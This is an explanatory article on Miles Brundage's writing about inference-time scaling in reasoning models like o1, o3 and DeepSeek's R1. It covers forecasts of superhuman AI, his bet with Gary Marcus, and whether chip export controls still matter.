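# Miles Brundage on the implications of inference-time scaling for AI safety and policy

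## What is inference-time scaling, and what did Brundage write about it?

Inference-time scaling means improving an AI model's answers by using more computing power while it works on a request, after training. This computing power is called inference compute or test-time compute. The idea became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early version of o1, a language model that reasons at length in writing before it replies. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left the company a month later. From then until mid-2025, he argued in blog posts and interviews that models like o1 bring superhuman AI closer and that no country will be able to monopolize it. He also argued that export controls on chips are still useful, and that regulators should focus more on whole companies than on individual AI systems.

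Brundage spent over six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist on the policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior advisor for AGI readiness. In that last role he advised executives and the board on preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and to be, and appear, less biased about the industry. He had also already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its staff publish, but for him "the constraints have become too much". Fortune (2024) reported this alongside an earlier dispute in which chief executive Sam Altman rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized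 the company. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, and he distinguished it from the question of whether they were on track to be ready in time.

Brundage also wrote in his farewell post that people inside the leading companies had seen for some years that scaling up inference, not just training, improves performance. He said outside analysis of what this means for policy had barely begun.

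### How a reasoning model is made and run

A reasoning model begins as an ordinary language model. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, engineers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers after each wrong guess. Brundage wrote in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that this stage teaches the model grammar, knowledge about the world and "rudimentary reasoning skills".

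Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, comes next. The model receives problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics or coding. It writes out an attempt, and a correct result earns a reward that makes similar reasoning more likely in future. Brundage writes that over many rounds, models such as o1 learn techniques like breaking a problem into chunks and checking their own work. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, lists much the same techniques, along with dropping an approach that is failing. The model does this reasoning in text called the chain of thought. It produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and every token requires a pass through the network, so a longer chain of thought uses more inference compute.

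A second way to use more computation on a question is to have the model attempt it many times and then pick one answer. OpenAI tried this on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for top US high-school math students. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training, improved only from 9% to 13% with the same 64-attempt vote. Voting helps little when most of the answers are wrong, so the model needed reinforcement learning before voting could help much.

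The value of extra attempts also depends on whether there is a way to tell good ones from bad ones. OpenAI tested a version of o1, with further training in programming, under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs for each problem, chose 50 using test cases and a scoring function, and scored 213 points. Choosing at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the system scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without a selection method, because the contest's grading identified the best submissions. Few questions outside mathematics and programming come with a grader like that.

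### What the o1 charts say about cost

The o1 announcement included two charts that have shaped most of the later debate. Both plot accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute o1 used during the test. In both, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off that axis.

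A made-up price list shows what such a line costs. Suppose a model gets 20% of a test right when it spends $1 of inference compute per question, and 80% when it spends $100, with a straight line between the two on a logarithmic axis. Then

accuracy = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(dollars per question),

so every tenfold increase in spending buys 30 points, and $10 buys 50%. Each further 10 points multiplies the bill by about 2.15. Going from 20% to 30% costs an extra $1.15 per question; going from 70% to 80% costs an extra $54 or so. On a line half as steep, the same climb from 20% to 80% would end at $10,000 per question.

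In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis looks like healthy progress when the cost of constant progress is in fact growing exponentially, which is usually a sign of brute force. He compared o1's curve with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution. The curves had much the same shape, so the chart alone cannot establish that o1 does better than blind repetition, though Ord guessed that it does. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, would be better evidence.

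That criticism is right about the chart, but it matters less than it first seems to, for two reasons. First, Ord himself estimated that the compute cost of a given AI capability falls by about a factor of four a year, at which rate a tenfold premium disappears in around 20 months. Second, users can save the expensive setting for the few problems that deserve it. The logarithmic curve does mean that a model's score should be reported along with what it cost to achieve. Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, proposed replacing single benchmark numbers with curves of performance against compute in his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

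### Three things that go by one name

People use "inference scaling" for at least three different activities, and they have different consequences.

One is the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length. This is strictly training, but it causes confusion because the model learns by generating huge numbers of attempts, and generating text is inference. The developer pays for it once, before release.

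Another is the compute a finished model spends answering users. Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), calls this inference-at-deployment. Here the bill arrives with every request. He gives a rough formula for the total compute a model uses over its life:

C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI,

where N is the number of parameters (the network's internal numbers), D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of requests and I the number of tokens per answer. Take his round figures for a model of GPT-4's class: a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens, a thousand tokens per answer. Serving users then overtakes pre-training after ten billion requests. Make every answer ten times longer and it does so after one billion. For a company with a popular product, longer reasoning on every request multiplies what is already the larger part of its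 costs. For somebody with one very hard question, a thousandfold increase barely registers.

Inference-during-training, Ord's other category, is compute that a lab uses to run its own models to build the next one. The modest version is to have a reasoning model write large amounts of high-quality text, such as computer-checked proofs and programs, and pre-train a new model on it. The ambitious version copies the method behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. DeepMind started with a network that suggested moves by something like intuition. Before each move, the program searched through many possible continuations, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search, which made it play better but required much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the network and search would choose together, and repeated the cycle. By the end, the program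 had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above any human. The network alone still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because it had learned to do much of what had previously required search.

When Ord wrote, it was not yet known whether the same loop would work for language models. He listed several ways it could fail, including an early plateau. If it does work, the cost objection from the o1 charts is much weaker, because the lab pays for the long reasoning during training and users get a better model at the ordinary price. People outside the lab would also find it harder to see this happening.

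Brundage mostly distinguishes between training and use. In the R1 post, he wrote that reasoning models need a lot of compute during use as well as training, more so than earlier models. He does not treat inference inside the lab as a separate category, so it helps to ask which kind of inference each of his claims depends on.

### Brundage's account of the method

Brundage gave his fullest technical account in an interview for the China-focused newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), published days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. He said he had spent months arguing with people who were sure that there was something elaborate behind o1, with Monte Carlo tree search a common guess. They did not want to believe that it was "basically reinforcement learning", with the model learning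 on its own to chain its thoughts together.

Brundage had worked at OpenAI and knew o1, which gives his account considerable weight, though he conceded that R1 was not conclusive evidence of how OpenAI had built it. R1 did show that more or less pure reinforcement learning is enough to get this behavior. He also mentioned a replication from Berkeley in which the choice of learning algorithm hardly mattered, while a stronger starting model helped. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also concludes that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm and that reinforcement learning makes it better at a kind of implicit search within the chain of thought. Much of Brundage's later argument depends on the method being simple, because a simple method is easier to copy than a secret one.

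Brundage compared the reasoning models of January 2025 to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could do some translation, question answering and summarizing, but none of it reliably. He told Schneider that reasoning models were likewise "the first ones that kind of work", built on a big, relatively simple idea that nobody had yet fully scaled. The comparison seems a fair description of how early the technology was. If it is also read as a forecast, it assumes that scaling reinforcement learning will improve models about as much as scaling pre-training did after GPT-2. The o1 charts could not show whether that assumption was right, because they had no numbers on the compute axis.

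In the same conversation he described inference compute as copying the smart thing, and added that an hour of Einstein's time is better than a minute. More copies let you do more jobs at once or make more attempts at one job, while more time lets each attempt go deeper. Brundage wanted both, and imagined systems making hundreds or thousands of attempts at a hard problem before choosing the best. By June 2025 he preferred another image, writing in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* that the amount of thinking you get from an AI system is becoming "like a knob you can tune". He added that whether a system counts as human-level depends partly on how much you are willing to pay to run it.

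In his farewell post, Brundage was already worried about unequal access to test-time compute. He expected companies to compete in selling it to customers who could afford more, and asked whether society was "sleepwalking into a world of cognitive haves and have-nots". Ord saw this beginning to happen a few months later, when OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

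No single essay sets out Brundage's whole view, and none of the pieces below has inference compute as its main subject. In the posts from late 2024 it is at most an aside: Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, mentions models with "less test-time compute applied per answer" as one way to give the world access to weaker versions of a powerful system. Brundage, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, looked ahead to "a true scaling up of reinforcement learning" and left the cost of running the results alone. The relevant pieces, in order:

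- October 2024: *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, on inference as a neglected policy topic and on unequal access.
- Late 2024: *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, a proposal for one international project to build the most advanced AI.
- December 20, 2024: *Time's Up for AI Policy*, written the day OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1.
- January 25, 2025: the ChinaTalk interview, on how o1 works and on export controls.
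- February 2, 2025: *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, on why nobody will monopolize superhuman AI.
- March 11, 2025: *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
- April 23, 2025: *America First Meets Safety First*, an article with Grace Werner that Brundage announced on his Substack, on competing and cooperating when an AGI monopoly is impossible.
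- May 18, 2025: *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, in which Brundage turns from individual AI systems to the companies that build them.
- June 7, 2025: *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, on AI capability as a matter of degree.

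## Do reasoning models bring superhuman AI sooner?

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, three months after o1, and Brundage published *Time's Up for AI Policy* the same day. He wrote that "AI that exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain" was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years". He thought o3 made it clear that superhuman coding and mathematics would arrive much sooner than many people expected. He predicted that superhuman legal and medical reasoning would follow, and eventually automated employees able to learn almost any job done on a computer. He admitted that he had no airtight argument. He also said AI companies had no secret insight, since the evidence behind their confidence was now public.

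Brundage argued that trial and error takes over where pre-training stops, and that with enough of it AI can "outperform humans at any well-defined task". He saw o3 as a product of this idea and expected much more to follow. He expected that within a few years at most, companies would scale up reinforcement learning properly, combine it with agents that can operate a computer, build much bigger datacenters and hand over more and more AI research to AI. He thought this would take a lot of experiments and bug fixes by thousands of people, but not "any major new paradigms". He also thought there would be enough ideas, chips and energy unless there was a war over AI or a catastrophe that led governments to crack down.

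Most of this argument is about training. Reinforcement learning happens before release, and bigger datacenters help with both training and use. Inference compute matters most for the agents and the automated research, because an agent uses it at every step of a task and a lab that automates its research has to run many agents. The forecast could come true even if long reasoning stayed too expensive for most customers, as long as the labs could afford it. But some of the most striking evidence available that day depended on enormous amounts of inference compute.

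### What o3 achieved, and at what price

The mathematics result surprised specialists most. The research group Epoch AI had launched the FrontierMath benchmark six weeks earlier. A quarter of its problems are olympiad-style, half are graduate-level, and a quarter are research problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of them, and OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *o3, Oh My* that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had not expected a score like that until the end of 2025. OpenAI also estimated o3's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, at 2,727. That would put it around 175th among human competitors and well above the median gold medalist at the International Olympiad in Informatics, who is rated 2,469.

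ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles, easy for people, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one grid into another and then applies it. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran o3 at two levels of compute. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times the compute. The lower setting cost roughly $20 a puzzle. The LessWrong forum post *o3* gives $4,000 a puzzle for the higher setting, while Ord put it at about $3,000 and pointed out that an untrained person would do the same puzzle for $3.

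The extra compute raised o3's score by 11.8 percentage points, or a little over 5 points for each tenfold increase. That is a small gain compared with those in the o1 charts. But o3 had already solved three quarters of the puzzles, and the extra compute cut its errors by about half.

In his Forethought essay on logarithmic charts, Ord objected that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. Even the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times the inference compute of the low-compute version of o1, and the expensive run used over a thousand times as much. A logarithmic axis makes those gaps look small. If costs fell fourfold a year, as he estimated, a thousandfold gap would still take about five years to close. Ord therefore saw the top score as a preview of what an ordinary budget would buy around 2030, and thought people were wrong to treat it as three months of progress. He also noted that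 o3, unlike o1, had been trained on ARC-AGI puzzles. An OpenAI researcher had already told other critics that these puzzles made up a tiny fraction of its training data.

This is a good reason not to judge the pace of progress from the ARC-AGI chart. It is a much weaker objection to Brundage's claim about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI announced a fairer comparison on the same day. The smaller o3-mini, at its medium setting, beat o1 on Codeforces and the 2024 AIME while using less inference compute, so extra compute per question can't explain its higher scores. Ord himself thought o3 was probably better than o1 at a given price, though he considered the public data weak evidence for this.

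Mowshowitz put the real gap between o1 and o3 at four or five months rather than three, because OpenAI had held o1 back for safety testing but announced o3 before testing it. He also doubted that many more jumps this large could be made the same way, because few questions are worth spending $10,000 to answer.

### Checkable answers and expensive copies

A more serious doubt is whether the gains will extend beyond the kind of "well-defined task" Brundage describes. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and a program that can check a proof can't easily judge the quality of a business plan. Several readers who commented on the *o3* post suspected that the gains would stay mostly within mathematics and programming.

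One of them offered a simple model of why. Suppose a system generates many candidate answers and judges each one's quality as Q + e, where Q is the true quality and e is the error in its judgment. Suppose also that the two best candidates have true qualities of 99.6 and 99.4 out of 100. With errors around 0.5, the system is more or less guessing between them, but with errors around 0.05, it reliably picks the better one. Training against exact feedback should make e tiny in mathematics, but e may stay large for business plans, and generating more candidates would then help much less there.

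The same commenter saw two ways around this. A model might grade its own work in the softer fields, or the judgment it develops in mathematics might carry over to them. The evidence for carry-over was modest at the time, since o1 led Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a wide margin in mathematics but by much less elsewhere.

Ord's other essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers how the compute needed for reasoning could limit the number of human-level AIs at first. A familiar worry about AGI is that a lab could train one human-level model and then immediately run a vast number of copies on the same chips. The number it can run is its total inference compute divided by the compute each copy needs. If a lab has enough chips for a million copies of an ordinary model, but human-level work takes a thousand times more reasoning, it can run only a thousand human-level copies. That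 would transform a research lab but have little effect on a national labor market.

Expensive inference could also make the transition less abrupt, because a lab can get some idea of what its next model will do by spending heavily on running the current one. Even so, the first superhuman systems may well arrive earlier, since a lab can pay for performance that it doesn't yet know how to train into a cheaper model. Expensive inference does delay mass deployment. At Ord's rate of falling costs, the thousand copies would become a million in about five years, or sooner if the lab set the first thousand to work on making AI cheaper, as it would have good reason to do.

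### The forecast two years on

In mathematics, the forecast has held up very well. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even people who expected rapid progress have underestimated it. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's mid-January prediction of how long a software task AI could handle that year already looked too conservative by early March.

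Automated AI research has also advanced. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

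The agents' results varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, for TechRadar, that the agents failed about 75% of the time on complex coding for inference. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. This is the part of Brundage's argument that depends most on inference compute, and at least one lab now considers that compute worth paying for on a large scale.

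Anthropic may be further along. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes the company's warning in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, because the speedup was already much larger than he had realized.

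It is harder to say how much of this is due to reinforcement learning. The best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the leading models' scores began rising about twice as fast when reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had made the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. That would support Brundage's view of how much more improvement the method could bring. It would also mean that each company's pace of improvement doubled once rather than continuing to accelerate.

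Pre-training then sped up too, which was not part of his argument. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI models using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The jump may partly reflect catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once.

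The broader capability indexes show no matching break. METR's researchers have suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, two models that predict text equally well can gain very different amounts from inference compute, and pre-training loss alone is a poor guide to what either can do.

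### The bet with Gary Marcus

Proofs and code are the easiest fields for this kind of training, but Brundage's forecast covered nearly every cognitive domain. Ten days after publishing it, he made a bet on the wider claim with Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. The hardest are writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

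Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, a bettor needs to be about 91% sure of winning to break even, but both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at risk. The budget suggested in the rules is about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort per task, which leaves plenty of room for expensive inference.

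Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of the books, the screenplays or the Nobel-caliber discoveries. In January 2025, 54 participants in a public forecasting question, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave him a 17% chance. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". That is hard to believe of the proof-translation task after the Riemann result, although the bet requires success on all twenty papers, from different areas of mathematics. It is easier to believe of the books and screenplays, because no program can score them. The bet is still open, with a year to go.

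In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) questions how much would follow even if Brundage won. Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself, but argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is compatible with Brundage's forecast about capability, but it counts against assuming that automated employees will take over jobs as soon as they exist.

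### The policy deadlines

Brundage once thought forecasts like this mattered less. In his farewell post from OpenAI, he recalled telling effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, that forecasting AI was not necessarily the best use of their time, since many policies made sense whatever the exact date. He changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent, so if it is urgent, someone has to explain why.

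*Time's Up for AI Policy* therefore called for "comprehensive AI regulation in the US" and "a dramatic improvement in government capacity on AI", such as more AI engineers and scientists with security clearance, by "the end of 2025, if not earlier". Brundage wrote that there was no time for "10,000 more papers and 100 more blue-ribbon commissions". He also called for "dramatic improvements in safety culture and processes at companies" and "significant progress in international dialogue on rules of the road for military AI". He wanted security to be the top priority.

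The United States missed the first deadline. *Bet on This* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) shows that the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn were still circulating drafts of a national framework in March 2026. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on further proposals: a California plan with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. The European Union, by contrast, had its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, one of the milestones Brundage had named, in place by September 2025, when a post from the AI Futures Project called it the world's first frontier AI regulation and "surprisingly thoughtful".

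His other three demands are hard to score. He wanted more engineers with security clearances but did not say how many, and he gave no test for a better safety culture or progress on military AI.

The US government eventually intervened without waiting for a comprehensive law. In June 2026, according to Fortune's *AI is minting billion dollar companies faster than ever* (2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-approved partners because of the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. Anthropic's Fable 5 was blocked at the time. Brundage was right that officials respond to urgency, but here the urgency came from what finished models could already do. Hashim and colleagues still thought it was too early to give up on policy, even though they were writing when some people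 expected AI to be training its own successors by the following summer.

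## Will the capability spread, and do chip export controls still matter?

In his February 2025 post on R1, Brundage argued that no country will have a monopoly on superhuman AI, because the ingredients are ordinary and followers catch up fast. He still called American export controls on AI chips, which the Biden administration introduced in October 2022 to hold back China, "more important than ever". He argued that even if China builds superhuman AI, the controls limit how much AI it can run, which matters more now that models need so much compute every time someone uses them.

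### Scale and skill

The ingredients Brundage had in mind were "scale", meaning computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and "skill", meaning dozens to hundreds of very talented scientists and engineers. China has both. At OpenAI, Brundage saw competitors reach each new level of performance within a few years at most, and usually within months. They tended to spend far less than OpenAI had, because by then researchers around the world had published many of the necessary tricks.

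Other estimates support him on cost. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim estimate that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for 12 years. That is 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction. At this rate, a company with an eighth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in two years without buying more chips. By then, the leader would have applied the same improvements to a bigger training run. Brundage also made this point, and thought such savings had helped OpenAI cut its prices for developers by more than 90% over time.

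Brundage allowed that the United States could end up with dramatically better models if automated engineers took over improving AI and set off an "intelligence explosion." He gave this possibility one sentence, which seems too little, since he had predicted six weeks earlier that labs would hand over more and more AI research to AI. The rivals he recalled had caught up with human researchers, but rivals might not catch up with a lab running a hundred thousand automated ones, and the number a lab can run depends on its chips.

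Even so, he thought second place would give China very powerful military and economic capabilities. He also thought nothing short of a war that would be ruinous for both sides could stop China entirely.

### How quickly DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview on November 20, 69 days later. R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on the AIME, a high-school mathematics exam, against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, though it did worse on graduate-level science. OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, as VentureBeat (2024) reported, and DeepSeek released R1 46 days later, on January 20, 2025. Brundage told Schneider that the gap was about two months and that Western companies had held a much longer lead with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

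OpenAI had said very little about how o1 worked. In his essay on AI as a liquid, Brundage argued that talented teams often need to know only that something is possible and roughly which direction to try.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for o1, and the two were also close in competitive programming. R1 trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek had therefore caught up mainly in fields where a program can check the answer.

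R1's low cost caused as much excitement as its scores. DeepSeek trained it on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 147,000 chip-hours in total, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes the base model, V3, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) pointed out that the published figure for V3 is also only a marginal cost, which leaves out the data center, the staff and the purchase of the chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

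R1 is poor evidence about what effective export controls can do because, as far as is known, DeepSeek built it with chips that the rules had failed to cover. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, but RAND found that it matched the performance of the restricted H100. The US government did not ban the H800 until October 2023, and Nvidia says it delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the ban. DeepSeek also had 10,000 older A100 chips from before the controls, and it used A100s for early experiments on a smaller model. US officials suspected that it had obtained H100s as well.

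### Copying a reasoning model

DeepSeek also showed a shortcut called distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It trained six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them containing reasoning written by an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek (2025) rated the two largest models as equal to OpenAI's o1-mini, and R1's license allowed anyone to distill it in the same way.

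In his newsletter, *Import AI 397*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called this the "most underhyped part of this release". He noted that OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought, which made it harder for others to train on. Once R1 was available for download, anyone could use it to generate reasoning examples and turn another good model into a reasoning model. Clark concluded that controls on who sees a chain of thought no longer mattered.

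Brundage told Schneider that it was unclear how well distillation would work in the long term, even for someone who can see the chain of thought, and that he expected companies to adapt. He mentioned a rumor that Anthropic was delaying the release of a large model to distill it into smaller ones before anyone else did.

It is also unclear how much DeepSeek relied on distillation. Ball thought it had probably trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, since V3's responses often described it as an OpenAI model. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s peer reviewers that it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples, though V3's training data from the web would have included some AI-generated text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's examples, but he told *Nature* that other labs' replications suggest DeepSeek had no need to copy. If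 he is right, better secrecy at OpenAI would have delayed R1 only a little, which supports Brundage's view that there is no secret ingredient to protect.

### Why a copy of the model is not enough

Brundage's main point about distillation was that it does not remove the need for chips. He asked Schneider to imagine that researchers had built the best possible reasoning model, an "R10/o10", and distilled it to the smallest size that kept its intelligence, and that China and the US both had it. Each country would still want many copies to work on cancer research, cybersecurity and homework at the same time, just as anyone with one Einstein would want more. He thought export controls would be "critically important" even in this extreme case.

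Suppose a country's chips can produce a billion tokens a day with some model, enough for a million answers of 1,000 tokens each or 10,000 answers of 100,000 tokens. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips can produce 100,000 of the short answers or 1,000 of the long ones. It can match the quality of any single answer, but it can answer only a tenth as many questions at that quality.

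Longer reasoning can make answers much more accurate. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that R1-Lite-Preview's AIME accuracy was 21% with under 1,000 tokens and 66.7% with over 100,000. If those rates held for every question, the larger fleet would get about 210,000 right answers a day from short reasoning but only 6,670 from long reasoning. Long reasoning is therefore wasteful for easy work but worthwhile for problems that short reasoning can't solve. A model can help by adjusting the length itself. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 does this to some extent but still writes too much on some simple questions.

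Brundage makes this argument more generally in his liquid essay. Everything about AI tends to leak, he writes, but some parts have a higher "viscosity" than others. Training a model takes dozens to thousands of ideas, which people can pass on in a paper or a conversation. Making advanced chips requires getting millions to billions of ideas right, and China was still behind after spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Someone who stole o1's weights could set up a rogue copy of the service but could not run it at OpenAI's scale without OpenAI's hardware.

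This reconciles the two claims, but it also shows that the claim about monopoly is modest. Brundage writes that some containers are bigger than others and that this "is different from someone having a monopoly". That is true, since a rival with a tenth of the chips could still design a weapon or break into a network. But if AI systems came to do most research and office work, a country with nine tenths of the world's chips would have nine tenths of the workforce. Having the same model might not reassure its rivals much. Brundage also suggests that a follower can match a leader by "spending more computing power to run worse algorithms", but a shortage of chips would prevent this.

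### Do the controls help or backfire?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls leak and may even be speeding China up. Chinese companies can buy chips on the black market or rent them in other countries. DeepSeek also had to find more efficient methods, whereas American engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well. Once China makes leading chips of its own, it will have both the hardware and the more efficient algorithms.

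Brundage thought these critics were confusing an imperfect policy with a counterproductive one. DeepSeek's success shows that the controls were imperfect, because they did not stop Chinese progress. They would be counterproductive only if they left China further ahead than it would have been without them. Brundage agreed that the chip shortage had made DeepSeek more efficient, but he asked why, if having fewer chips were an advantage, one wouldn't take them away from American companies too. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

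In its reply to the critics, RAND adds that scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can run, and therefore how many efficient methods it can discover. It argues that if scarcity were good for innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field. These are good answers to the claim that DeepSeek benefited from the controls, but they are weaker against the long-run worry about Chinese chipmaking. Brundage told Schneider he was not sure whether the controls had led China to invest more in its own chips. RAND was more confident. It found that Huawei's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation.

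Ball reached much the same view as Brundage within days of R1's release. He wrote that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized" and that export controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from matching a particular benchmark. They can, however, deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions or billions of people, and he expected the economic and military benefits to come from AI use on that scale.

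In an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim had described how such a shortage builds up. A company that can serve one million users instead of ten million earns less money and collects less data, so it can afford fewer chips for its next model. It also has fewer AI agents to help with its own research. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry in the same interview, was not convinced that China was short of chips. Renting them reportedly cost less there than in the US, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not increased their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google and Microsoft had. Withholding chips would achieve little if Chinese companies did not want more of them, but longer reasoning makes companies more likely to want them because it raises the compute needed for each user.

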